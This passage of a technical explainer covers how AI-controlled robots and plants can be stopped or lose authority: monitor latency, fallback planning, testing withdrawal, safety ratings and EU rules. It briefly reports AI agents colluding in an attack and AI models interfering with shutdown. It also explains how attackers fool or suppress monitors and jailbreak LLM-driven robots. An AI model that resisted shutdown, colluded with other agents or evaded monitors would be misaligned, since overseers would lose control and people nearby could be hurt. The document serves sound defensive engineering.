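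Remote supervisors also have to divide their attention. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

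A backlog can build quickly. If ten assistants each take 30 seconds per request, they can handle 20 requests a minute. If 30 arrive every minute, 150 are waiting after 15 minutes, and the newest will wait seven and a half minutes. The team may be large enough on every normal day, but a power cut, a storm or a bad software update makes many machines send the same request at once. Staffing based on the average number of requests will then leave too few assistants.

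The Waymo cars could consult a person, and stopping to ask is often sensible, but a car waiting at a junction blocks other traffic, possibly including fire engines. Before a machine is designed to refer decisions to a person, someone has to check that it can wait safely through the longest likely queue for a reply. Waymo described the confirmation requests as a precaution from its early deployment and said it was adapting them to the size of its fleet.

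### Reaching the stop button

A person who is present may recognise trouble immediately but be unable to stop it. Mint reported that in 2026 a humanoid robot danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. A monitor might not have flagged the restaurant robot's movements, because the same dance would have been correct on a stage, but the staff could see that the robot was in the wrong place for it.

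Suppose a waiter 5 m away takes one second to notice the problem and about three more to walk over. By then the robot's arms may have swung several times. If the only stop button is on the robot's body, the waiter also has to come within reach of those arms. If the button cuts the power, the robot may fall on the waiter.

With a wireless stop on their belt, the waiter could stop the robot without having to walk over to it or risk getting close. The device would need the same protection against lost signals as any other revocation message. It also helps to test the stop with the people who will use it, at the busiest time of day, and to measure the delay from the robot's first wrong movement until it is still, because a test that starts when an engineer presses the button leaves out most of the human response.

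### When a person is the better judge

People are most useful when the machine can wait without causing harm and the answer depends on something its sensors cannot detect. A nurse may know that a doctor changed a prescription that morning, and a robot can hold the bottle for three minutes while the nurse checks. A chemist may recognise that an ordinary temperature setpoint belongs to another product, and the reactor can stay at its old setpoint while the chemist looks at the new one.

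Oktenli recommends that a system pause for a limited time before any action with serious consequences, and abandon the action if nobody authorises it. This is a good default for an unknown bottle of tablets, but a bad one for an inhaler during an asthma attack, when waiting is dangerous. The designer has to decide which actions can wait, ideally with the people who do the work now.

People are poorly suited to continuous monitoring, because they get bored, and to decisions due within a second or two. Software can monitor for hours, and physical limits can act in milliseconds. The number of requests a person has to judge also matters, because a nurse who can carefully consider two unusual requests in a shift will probably start pressing "yes" without looking if there are 200.

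A patient who shouts, pulls away or goes pale while a robot is lifting them may be in danger before any monitor detects it, and the patient or a visitor may notice first. Either should be able to stop the robot without proving that something is wrong or finding someone with permission. Because they may not know that letting go would drop the patient, their button should end the lift in the way engineers have planned for that phase. Staff trained to use an emergency stop should have a separate one.

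## Acting before a slow judgement is finished

GPT-4o took 14 seconds to judge a video, and a nurse may need minutes to check a prescription, but the warehouse robot crosses 2 m of clear floor in under two seconds. If it carries on as usual while it waits, the answer may come too late, but if it stops at every doubt, it will get little work done. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, calls this a trade-off between safety and latency, because the delay while diagnosing a problem may cause the collision that the diagnosis should have prevented. The machine therefore needs something to do while it waits that stays safe whichever way the judgement goes.

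### A fast alarm and a slow judge

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, describe a system for drones named AESOP, after the author of "The Tortoise and the Hare". It works as follows:

1. An object detector turns each camera image into a short description, such as "another drone on the landing pad". A small language model converts the description into an embedding, and a fast monitor compares it with embeddings from past flights in which nothing went wrong.
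2. Meanwhile, a planner repeatedly computes the drone's path over the next few seconds. Besides the normal route, it computes recovery plans, each ending somewhere the drone can safely stay, such as another landing site. All these plans start with the same command, so the drone's next move never closes off every recovery.
3. If the scene differs too much from past flights, the monitor raises an alarm and sends the description to an LLM.
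4. The drone now follows a path that the recovery plans share. This path lasts for a time K, the longest the LLM should take to answer, and the plans separate only after that.
5. The LLM either judges the anomaly harmless, in which case the drone resumes its route, or chooses one of the recovery plans.

During step 4, the drone usually slows down. The fast monitor can slow the drone but can't make it abandon the flight.

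The researchers simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment, and assumed the LLM would answer within 1.5 seconds.

| Planner | Flights that reached the place the LLM chose |
|---|---|
| Looks for a recovery plan only after the LLM answers | 15% |
| Keeps recovery plans ready but ignores the LLM's delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The second planner did poorly because the drone kept flying while the LLM was working, and by the time the LLM chose a landing site, the drone could no longer reach it. A fallback therefore has to remain available until the decision arrives, not just until someone asks for it. The 100% follows from a mathematical proof, which assumes that the drone moves as its model predicts and that the LLM answers within K. The proof shows that the planner kept the landing sites within reach, but not that the LLM chose well among them.

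On a real drone, the object detector and the small language model together took 53 milliseconds, so the fast check could run more than ten times a second. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made the slow judgement, took 3.1 seconds on average, twice as long as the simulation had allowed. GPT-4 was more accurate in an earlier test, but with step-by-step reasoning it took 18.9 seconds, longer than the planner's 10-second horizon. The drone correctly diverted when another drone occupied its landing site, and carried on after a harmless keyboard triggered an alarm. The demonstrations covered only a few scenarios, and the drone flew at under 1 m/s.

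AESOP leaves to future work what a machine should do when an answer arrives late, which is a weakness for revocation. The researchers set the time limit for an answer, K, to 4.3 seconds because 95% of 500 trial queries finished within that time, so one answer in 20 would arrive late. No answer was late in their flights, but a machine that makes these queries every day will eventually get a late one.

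The fast monitor can also miss an anomaly, in which case the LLM is not consulted. In the researchers' separate simulations, the best text-based monitor caught 95% of anomalies, and GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous ones it was asked about. If both rates applied to one robot and the errors were independent, the two together would catch about 85% of dangerous anomalies.

The third weakness is false alarms. In most of the tests, the threshold allowed an alarm on about 5% of normal observations, so at ten checks a second the drone could spend much of its time hesitating. New surroundings made this worse for a monitor that compared images directly. In simulated driving, its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% when its stored examples left out the routes on which anomalies appeared.

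### Preparing fallbacks in advance

AESOP's designers chose its recovery places. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system meant to let a drone find its own. FORTRESS runs its slow models during normal flight. A vision-language model marks possible landing points, such as empty flat roofs, in about 6 seconds. Another model lists what could go wrong in the area, such as high temperatures or people nearby, which takes 4 to 16 seconds depending on which model is used. FORTRESS stores both results.

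With FORTRESS, a drone does not have to wait for a large model when a monitor triggers a fallback. FORTRESS compares descriptions of what is near each possible path with a stored list of dangers, which takes 0.011 seconds, and then plans a path in 1.28 seconds on average. If it finds no safe path to one roof, it tries another.

In simulation, FORTRESS found safe plans more than 90% of the time. A planner based on AESOP, which kept 2 m from physical obstacles regardless of what they were, chose paths close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. A third planner stayed 4 m from every object it detected and often found nowhere to land, so too much caution can remove safe options as well as dangerous ones.

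The evidence for the fast comparison is mixed. On data from a four-legged robot on a building site, it recognised 82% of unsafe scenes with one embedding model but only 51% with another. OpenAI's o4-mini, queried directly, recognised all the unsafe scenes but wrongly rejected 30% of the safe ones. Such a query took 2.7 seconds on average. A designer who used FORTRESS would have to test the embedding model at the actual site.

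At full speed, the warehouse robot would travel 1.5 m during the 1.28 seconds of planning, so it would need to start braking before the new plan was ready. Stored places also go out of date. A roof that was empty a minute ago may now have people on it, so FORTRESS checks for hazards again when it plans the path.

### Letting the clock decide

*Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a method that works without knowing how long the judge, an onboard language model, will take. The robot reads a corridor sign or a delivery request, and the model works out what it means. Meanwhile, the robot follows its current plan and calculates the last moment at which it could start braking without coming too close to a wall or to where pedestrians may have walked by then. It brakes at that moment, whether or not the model has answered. If an answer arrives in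 time, the robot takes a new route only if that route passes the same check.

This lets the robot follow the old plan only until an expiry time that depends on the surroundings. It solves AESOP's problem with late answers, because the robot ends up standing still if the model never replies.

Iqbal simulated 81,000 missions using recorded answers from Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The robot entered a closed corridor in 25% of missions when the model answered immediately, but in only 1% when it used full reasoning. On a desktop computer with limited reasoning, driving on until the deadline led to 64% fewer late arrivals than stopping as soon as the model began reasoning. On a robot's computer that was also processing camera images, full reasoning took so long that too many missions finished late.

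The robot never hit anyone while moving. In 23% of the main missions, and in 32% of the missions in which a robot's computer controlled the simulated robot live, pedestrians walked into it after it had stopped. The pedestrians in Iqbal's simulation never gave way, so the figure should be lower with real people, but a robot stopped in a 3 m corridor is still an obstacle.

### How fast the robot may drive while it waits

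The simplest provisional restriction is a speed limit. The stopping-distance formula given earlier can be solved for speed:

v = a × (√(τ² + 2D/a) − τ)

Here D is the clearance minus the margin, and τ, the delay before braking, now includes the wait for the judge. Suppose the warehouse robot has 2.0 m of clearance and a 0.20 m margin, it brakes at 1.6 m/s², and the judge takes 3 seconds. The robot can then travel at no more than about 0.57 m/s. At that speed, it would cover 1.70 m while waiting and 0.10 m while braking.

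| Time before braking starts | Highest speed with 2.0 m of clearance |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.28 m/s (above the robot's full speed of 1.2 m/s) |
| 3 s | 0.57 m/s |
| 4.3 s (AESOP's K) | 0.41 m/s |
| 14 s (GPT-4o judging a video) | 0.13 m/s |

The 3 seconds have to include every delay before the brakes act. If the brakes act 0.25 seconds after the judge finishes, the speed limit falls to 0.53 m/s. The robot would need 4.25 m of clear floor to keep its full speed with a 3-second judge.

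A fast alarm lets the robot drive faster most of the time. Suppose it is travelling at 1.2 m/s when an alarm sounds 2.0 m from an unfamiliar object. It covers 0.30 m before it starts to brake. If it then slows to 0.42 m/s and holds that speed for the rest of the judge's 3 seconds, it can still stop at the edge of its margin. A false alarm delays it by about two seconds. Without the fast monitor, the robot would have to drive at 0.57 m/s wherever it had only 2.0 m of clearance, in case something needed judging. The higher speed, however, depends on the monitor detecting the object in time.

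The rule assumes that the obstacle stays still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 4.8 m in 3 seconds, so if they start 2.0 m away, waiting for the judge is unsafe at any robot speed. The scanner that triggers the robot's stop must keep working throughout.

A plant can restrict setpoints in a similar way. If a chemist needs ten minutes to review a new reactor temperature, the enforcement point could limit the setpoint to moving 0.2 °C a minute during the review. The setpoint would then have moved by at most 2 °C when the chemist answered. This approach works only if the old setpoint is still suitable.

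### Judging before the action, or within the control cycle

Another way to gain time is to start the judgement earlier. RoboGuard, described above, checks a plan before the robot moves. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) checks each step of a software agent's work and decides whether to execute it, ask a person or refuse. Each check took 1.57 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for a simpler guard that answers only "safe" or "unsafe". The slower guard also gives a reason and, when it asks a person, a specific question. The extra 1.4 seconds may be worthwhile if they save the person from reconstructing what happened.

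Checking every step takes too long when the judge is slow. *LEASH* (2026) puts three safety gates around a robot's planner. In early tests, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds per gate, and a task needed ten or more checks, so the total wait was over three minutes. The researchers then switched to a type of model that answers a fixed question with a score instead of writing text.

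One of these gates, the action gate, reviews each movement or skill the planner proposes. Another, the commit gate, can block an operation but cannot end the task, so the planner has to find a safer action or give up.

A fresh check is most valuable just before an action that can't be undone, such as letting go of a bottle or opening a feed valve. Part of that check can begin early. A care robot whose judge takes 20 seconds could have the bottle's label checked on the way to the ward and the patient's identity checked at the bedside. The robot should hold the bottle until both answers arrive, and the approval should expire quickly so that the robot can't use it for the next patient.

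Some semantic checks are now fast enough to run on every command:

- *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that takes its safety constraint in ordinary language. In its faster mode, it needs about 42 milliseconds to process the images and the constraint and less than one more to choose a safe action.
- *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses a VLA's own attention, meaning which parts of the image most influence its output, to work out which object the robot is reaching for. The filter then keeps the arm away from everything else. It takes 49 milliseconds, just within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

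These times are averages, and the second filter has only one millisecond to spare, so some cycles could overrun. It also relies on the model it supervises, so if the VLA reaches for the wrong bottle, the filter will treat that bottle as the target. Such filters are better suited to enforcing constraints like "keep away from the glass" than to checking whether the robot is holding the right person's medicine.

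Delaying commands can itself be dangerous. In 4,000 paired simulations, *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) found that delay did almost no harm when the camera had the same viewpoint as in training, but became a major source of unsafe behaviour when the viewpoint changed. A judge that holds up every command may therefore do most harm in unfamiliar conditions, where it is needed most. The study covered one robot model and imitated the delay in software, so this evidence is preliminary. It favours letting the controller keep running under a temporary restriction while a slow judge works, rather than making every command wait.

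### Matching the response to the evidence

Since alarms differ in how reliable they are, Eide and Holt give them different consequences. ARC-2 has four layers of triggers.

| Layer | What triggers it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hard safety limits | A collision, excessive force, or a sudden move outside the approved conditions | Start the safe transition immediately |
| 2. Critical failure of one ability | An extreme deviation on one measure, for example if the robot can no longer recognise people | Narrow its authority immediately and re-evaluate it |
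| 3. Behavioural spiral | Deviations that are large, growing quickly and correlated across several subsystems | Narrow its authority and re-evaluate it; suspend or revoke if the problem continues |
| 4. Combined risk score | A weighted total of all the measures passes a threshold | Monitor more closely, reduce the robot's scope or add human oversight |

Layer 3 requires all its conditions to hold at once, so on its own it would miss a sudden, severe failure in a single subsystem. Layer 2 covers that case, and Layer 4 handles weak evidence. Eide and Holt argue that real spirals are so rare that most alarms will be false however the signals are combined, and that the response to an alarm should therefore cause little disruption.

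Briefly slowing the robot at each alarm makes sense because false alarms then waste little time. For the monitor discussed earlier, with 3,600 false alarms in 1,000 hours, a slowdown that loses two seconds per alarm adds up to two hours. If each alarm led to a ten-minute re-evaluation instead, the loss would be 600 hours.

Eide and Holt have no data for setting the thresholds. They want each authorisation to state the longest allowed delay between a trigger and its response, but suggest no figures. It is also unclear where their scheme should handle doubt about a single action. The layers mostly measure how far a robot has drifted from its certified behaviour, and doubt about one half-legible medicine label might hardly change a combined score.

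Another gap is gradual change at the site. When the site no longer matches the one where the robot was certified, ARC-2 calls for recertification or revised operating conditions instead of narrower authority. Eide and Holt reason that the certificate has become outdated while the robot itself has not got worse. But a person in the aisle faces the same danger either way, and the robot could keep its full authority during the review.

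### Amazon Robotics' proposed supervisor

A design from Amazon Robotics would slow the robot down in that situation. In the workshop presentation *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026), the company's head of robotics safety, considers warehouse robots that travel at up to 2.0 m/s among people. In one scenario, a change in lighting reduces the AI's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without any component failing. In the starting design, the robot can only carry on or make an emergency stop.

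Negri adds a Runtime Safety Supervisor between the human operator and the robot's navigation controller. Its monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, drift, delays and failing sensors. Its state predictor uses a virtual model to estimate upcoming risks. Its decision engine can then change the robot's operating mode, limit its speed or trigger an emergency stop.

Under the proposal, the robot must slow to 0.5 m/s or less within 2.0 seconds when the monitor detects drift, unfamiliar inputs or a degraded sensor. It must respond faster when it detects a person within its braking distance, issuing a stop command within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases and within 150 milliseconds in all cases. The existing motion controller, which runs on dedicated real-time hardware, still handles this stop.

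At 2.0 m/s, a robot could travel almost 4 m before the slower response took full effect, so this response cannot replace the stop, but it does help when the stop fails. The 100 milliseconds begin only once the AI's perception has detected the person, and in another of Negri's scenarios, a robot misses workers in yellow vests because its training data did not prepare it for them. If the robot had already slowed to 0.5 m/s because its inputs looked unfamiliar, it would hit them with less force.

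Negri also treats a robot that cannot move as a hazard, and requires that fewer than 2% of safety interventions create a new hazard. The presentation marks all eight safety requirements as satisfied, but this applies only to the design on paper. In March 2026, analysis and simulation were still under way, and Amazon had not yet scheduled the two trials, the first with 10 robots for 30 days and the second with 120 robots for six months.

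### Who may command a stop

One position is that only deterministic rules should command a stop. A deterministic rule, such as "brake if the scanner detects anything within 0.95 m", gives the same output for the same input within a known time. Engineers can test it thoroughly and calculate its worst case. A language model can respond late, can give different answers to the same question, and raises many more false alarms. If every false alarm stopped the robot, workers would soon look for a way to switch the model off.

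A deterministic rule is only as reliable as its input. Amazon's stop runs on predictable hardware but depends on an AI system to detect the person. A rule that takes its input from a laser scanner avoids that dependence, but the scanner can't read a medicine label.

The opposing view is that a judge that can recognise the problem should be able to stop the machine directly. A robot can give a patient the wrong tablets without breaking any physical limit, so a judge that had to wait for a physical rule to trigger could not prevent it. But with a direct stop, a mistaken judgement would also stop the machine, and the harm may be serious if the robot is lifting someone at the time.

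A compromise is to let semantic monitors reduce authority but never increase it. The enforcement point would accept a monitor's order to lower a speed limit, shrink the working area or keep hold of an object, but reject any request from it to loosen a limit. This works well for the tablets, because the robot keeps hold of them. It also works for a setpoint that belongs to another product, as long as the reactor can stay at its old setpoint.

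But less authority does not always mean less risk:

- A robot parked across a fire exit needs to move. A lower speed limit would keep it there longer.
- If an AI system controls the compressor's recycle valve, a limit on how fast it may move the valve could cause the surge that a quick opening would have prevented.
- Slowing a robot that is lifting a patient prolongs the lift.
- A correction can take a robot into situations that its AI system never learned to handle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) warns that a safety filter can shift a model away from the behaviour in its training demonstrations, and tries to make it more robust with more varied demonstrations.

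Designers can avoid some of this harm by restricting movement only in the dangerous direction. The recycle valve could open at full speed but close slowly. For the fire exit, the judge needs to be able to request a planned exit, in which a fallback controller drives the robot clear. AESOP works somewhat like this. Its LLM decides whether to abandon the flight but can choose only among recovery plans that the planner has checked.

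The best arrangement is probably to let a semantic monitor choose from a short list of restrictions and exits that engineers have tested for the current phase of the task. A fast alarm would trigger a mild restriction. A confirmed judgement, or no answer by the deadline, would trigger a planned exit, which may include a controlled stop. Only deterministic rules and people would trigger emergency stops. A mistaken monitor could still cause a needless stop, but the machine could make that stop safely.

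This recommendation rests on reasoning and separate experiments with different machines. A direct test would run the same robot under all three arrangements and count the injuries and near misses that each arrangement prevents, as well as those that unnecessary restrictions cause. Amazon's planned trials could provide some of this evidence if they record what happens after each intervention, as Negri proposes.

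## Testing the withdrawal under faults and attacks, and restoring authority

An exit that works in a planned demonstration may still fail when authority ends halfway through a lift. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing authorisation at random points in a task and comparing what the machine does with the approved exit plan. Engineers who choose the moment themselves may pick one when the machine is steady. The two-legged robot described earlier was much safer to stop while walking than while picking something up.

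### A test procedure

A test of the warehouse robot could work as follows:

1. Fence off an aisle, use dummies in place of people, and write down the approved exit state and the deadline for each phase of the task.
2. Let the robot work normally until a random moment that neither the AI system nor its developers know in advance.
3. Withdraw the AI system's authority by the route that a real monitor would use.
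4. Record when each stage finishes, from the first sign of trouble to the last physical effect, such as a crate coming to rest.
5. Compare the result with the approved exit state, and keep watching for a few minutes in case the robot restarts.

Some trials should begin with the sign that is meant to trigger withdrawal, such as a pallet pushed into the aisle. A trial that begins with someone pressing a "withdraw" button skips detection and decision, which took up 0.50 of the 1.15 seconds in the robot's worst-case time budget.

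All the times have to come from one clock. If the robot's clock is 50 milliseconds behind the monitor's, a message that took 20 milliseconds will seem to arrive 30 milliseconds before the monitor sent it. A high-speed camera that films both the monitor's warning light and the robot's wheels avoids this problem.

The test also has to check for work that continues after authority is withdrawn. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for AI agents that manage broadband networks. An employee assigns an agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a queued account update and a pending message to a vendor, and withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks, without relying on a green light on a dashboard, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid and the delegated tasks ended. For the warehouse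 robot, the tester could leave two pallets in its queue and a conveyor job delegated to a second agent before withdrawing authority.

Testing one machine at a time can miss what several do together. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for drills on whole teams of agents and cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A warehouse should at least test withdrawing authority from the whole fleet at once, and from one robot while others wait for it. In laboratory experiments, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so proof that a machine has stopped should come from sensors and records that the AI system cannot alter.

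Engineers can test withdrawal at random times during normal running, because the reactor then moves gradually to a stored setpoint. Testing the exit used when the vessel is more than 10 °C above normal is riskier, so engineers could try it first on a simulator, then on the real vessel filled with a liquid that does not react.

### Adding faults

A withdrawal is most likely to fail when something else has already gone wrong, so the tester should repeat the trials with faults.

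| Fault | How to create it | What the warehouse robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Lost messages | Block the radio link just after a renewal | Begin its exit within 0.5 s, when a five-miss lease runs out |
| Frozen monitor | Halt the program that does the checking, but leave the rest of the computer running | Begin its exit, because renewals have ceased |
| Full load | Carry the heaviest approved crate | Stop within the distance allowed and keep hold of the crate |
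| Stale map | Put a pallet where the map shows clear floor | Detect the pallet with its scanner and stop in front of it |

Unplugging the monitor is too easy a test, because a computer without power sends no renewals. If the computer only partly freezes, a program that still works may keep sending them. The test for lost messages should continue until the link returns, because delayed commands may then arrive together.

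Faults can also combine. A fully loaded robot may pass behind steel shelving, which blocks its radio, and then meet a pallet that is missing from its map. Four faults, each present or absent, give 16 combinations, and testing each combination in five phases of the task takes 80 sets of trials. Engineers will probably have to start with combinations whose faults share a cause or that leave the least time to respond.

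### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robot passes every trial. If each withdrawal fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. With no failures in 3,000 trials, it is about 0.1%. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. If engineers then repair the fault, they have to start the count again, because the earlier trials tested the system before the repair.

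The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Withdrawing authority at random times can miss a phase in which withdrawal often fails. Suppose releasing a crate takes one second of a 60-second cycle. Only about five of 300 random withdrawals would fall within that second, and five trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. It is better to test each phase separately, at random moments within it. With five phases, 300 trials per phase and five minutes per trial, this takes 125 hours. Repeating it for all 16 combinations of faults would take 2,000 hours.

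A few trials can still expose a bad exit. In simulation, the two-legged robot's standing stop failed at least 28% of the time. A stop that fails 28% of the time has only a 1% chance of passing 14 trials in a row.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that a machine needs no more than once a year, each level sets a range for the average probability that the function fails when needed.

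| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Clean trials to show that it is below the upper limit | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 | 2.5 hours |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 | 25 hours |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 | 250 hours |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

This table might apply to the reactor's shutdown system, but it doesn't apply to a warehouse robot that loses its authority several times a day, because IEC 61508 rates functions in frequent use by dangerous failures per hour. For such functions, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this through operation alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years of continuous operation for one robot, or more than three years for a fleet of 100.

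For this reason, engineers base a SIL on analysis and design rather than on a count of successful stops, even in the ranges where counting enough stops is practical. They calculate the rate of hardware failures from data on each part, add redundancy and self-tests, and follow a controlled development process to keep mistakes out of the software. They then run trials to check whether the finished machine behaves as they assumed in the calculation.

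### Whether withdrawal needs a safety rating

IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 apply these ideas to machinery. The first uses SIL 1 to 3, and the second uses performance levels a to e. Under ISO 13849, a designer chooses the level by considering how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are near it and whether they could avoid the harm. A heavy robot that works among people all day, but slowly enough for them to step aside, would need level d, which, like SIL 2, means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

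Nobody has settled whether withdrawing an AI system's authority has to meet such a level. Eide and Holt write that the answer depends on the deployment and on how the withdrawal mechanism can fail. As a starting point, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure that eliminates or reduces a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk.

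By this definition, withdrawal is a safety function when it keeps a robot from hitting someone. It is harder to call it one when a robot loses its authority because a permit has expired and the robot is no more dangerous than it was the day before. A mechanism that does both jobs would need the rating that the more dangerous job requires.

The argument for requiring a safety rating is that people will rely on the mechanism. If a site lets a robot work faster near people because a monitor can withdraw its authority, a failure of that monitor can injure someone, whether the site calls it safety equipment or governance. One objection is that nobody knows how to show that a language model misses fewer than one danger in a million hours, so a strict requirement might lead designers to leave out a useful monitor.

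Splitting the function in two would answer much of this objection. Engineers can use established methods to rate the part from the safety controller's "authority withdrawn" input to the exit state. The language model that triggers the input stays unrated, and the risk assessment has to show that the machine's risk is acceptable without relying on the model. If a care robot fails that test, it needs another protection, such as a medicine drawer that opens only when a barcode matches the patient's wristband.

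The ratings are also limited because they count only dangerous failures, and engineers usually treat an unnecessary stop as a safe failure. For a robot that is lifting a patient, the assessment should count unnecessary withdrawals as dangerous too.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the older Machinery Directive with no transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an article by a law firm. The Regulation does not mention withdrawing authority from an AI system in its rules on stopping and starting, but several of those rules affect how a designer can do it:

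- *Emergency stop.* It must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may only back up other safeguards, not replace them.
- *Holding with the power on.* If a stop leaves the motors powered, the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition. This covers a robot that has lost its authority and is holding a crate.
- *Lost power or network.* Neither the loss nor the return of a connection may lead to a hazard. The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding, and a stop command that someone has already given must still work.
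- *Restarting.* Someone has to restart the machine deliberately, whatever the cause of the stop. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard.
- *Bypassing.* Protective devices must not be easy to bypass or disable.

The rule on emergency stops doesn't specify a time in seconds, so each designer still has to work out the deadline. The rule on lost connections supports using leases, provided the exit state is safe when a lease lapses.

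EU rules are stricter when the safety function itself uses AI. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery that an outside body must assess, and two of them cover safety functions that rely on "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Gowling WLG reads this as covering any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions. A maker could argue that a model which stops learning before sale does not evolve, so a company that plans to use such a model as a safety monitor should settle the question with an assessor early. Gowling WLG adds that makers must protect safety-critical software and signals against corruption, and design the machine so that a cyberattack does not create a hazard.

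The EU AI Act duties described earlier, such as providing a stop button and reporting serious incidents, will probably not apply directly to most of these machines. The 2026 amendments took machinery and its AI safety components out of the Act's high-risk rules, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, a trade-union opinion piece. The European Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary, describes the change as avoiding duplicate requirements while keeping equivalent protection. The unions object that nobody yet knows what the replacement requirements will contain. Makers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but those standards do not create a legal duty.

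### False alarms and hidden dangers

An attacker can send a withdrawal system false signals to force a machine to stop, or suppress signals to keep it running when it should stop. Eide and Holt warn that the monitoring layer is vulnerable to both attacks.

Some protections against one attack make another easier. Suppose three monitors watch the warehouse robot. If any one of them can withdraw authority, an attacker who controls one can force a stop, but has to control all three to hide a danger. If all three have to agree, the attacker needs all three to force a stop but only one to hide a danger. If two have to agree, the attacker needs two for either purpose. This helps only if the monitors differ, because three copies of the same program share the same flaws.

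Digital signatures prevent an attacker from forging a renewal or a withdrawal, but not from jamming the radio. If the AI's authority is a lease, jamming stops the robot because the renewals don't arrive, whereas without a lease it blocks the withdrawal. A stop is usually the better result, but repeated stops can lead staff to switch the monitor off, which leaves the robot unprotected against a later attack.

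Random trials are a poor test of a stop against an attacker who can choose when to act. A stop that fails in 1% of random trials may fail every time during one particular second of the task. To test against attacks, the tester should find the worst phase of the task, withdraw authority there, and check that the exit is still acceptable.

In 2017, attackers entered the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and used malware, later named Triton, to reprogram controllers in its safety instrumented system. This system was the plant's last line of defence, like the shutdown system in the example reactor. A physical key on the controllers can lock out changes, but someone had left it in the position that allows them. Some controllers then detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the plant down, and an investigation then uncovered the malware. FireEye, the security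 company that described the attack that December, thought the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage.

The redundant processors helped the plant, but it shut down because the attackers made a mistake, and a designer cannot count on that. The route an AI system uses to write setpoints must not reach the equipment that programs the safety controllers. The controllers' key should stay in the locked position except during planned work, and a test of the withdrawal path should include checking the key's position.

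Robots had similar weaknesses. iDNES.cz's *IT odborníci varují* (in Czech) reports a test from the same year in which the security company Trend Micro remotely altered the settings of an ABB robot that was drawing a straight line. The arm drew the line two millimetres out of place. Limits on speed or force would not detect such a shift, though it could ruin a weld. ABB, which had lent the robot for the test, was already working on repairs.

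More recent robots also have the weaknesses of AI models. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use large general-purpose models. In the work it cites, researchers got robots controlled by language models to carry out harmful actions, sometimes by voice. Other attacks began outside the robot, for example in a tampered software package. Gong and colleagues classify each risk by where it starts, because the harm often appears in a different part of the system. A monitor that shares its model, cloud service or software packages with the AI system could therefore fail in the same attack.

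The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, includes cybersecurity requirements. The testing company SGS announced that it had verified a Dobot robot against them in February 2026, covering access control, secure communication and software updates, among other things. That list does not include timing a stop during an attack, so a site would have to add that test.

Eide and Holt call for making the monitors redundant, having their components verify one another's integrity, and checking the monitoring data for anomalies. For example, a distance reading that stays exactly the same while the robot drives down an aisle suggests that someone has frozen the signal.

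### Returning authority

After a withdrawal, someone has to decide whether the AI system may command the machine again. Eide and Holt propose a route back that includes a period in which a person confirms each important action, a supervised trial and an audit. A revoked system also has to pass its full certification again. They require an analysis of the root cause before authority returns, but it makes sense to finish it before the robot moves at all. Otherwise, the person who confirms its actions will not know which mistake to look for. The sequence would then be:

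1. preserve the record;
2. find the cause and repair it;
3. run with a person confirming each action;
4. run under supervision;
5. renew the approval.

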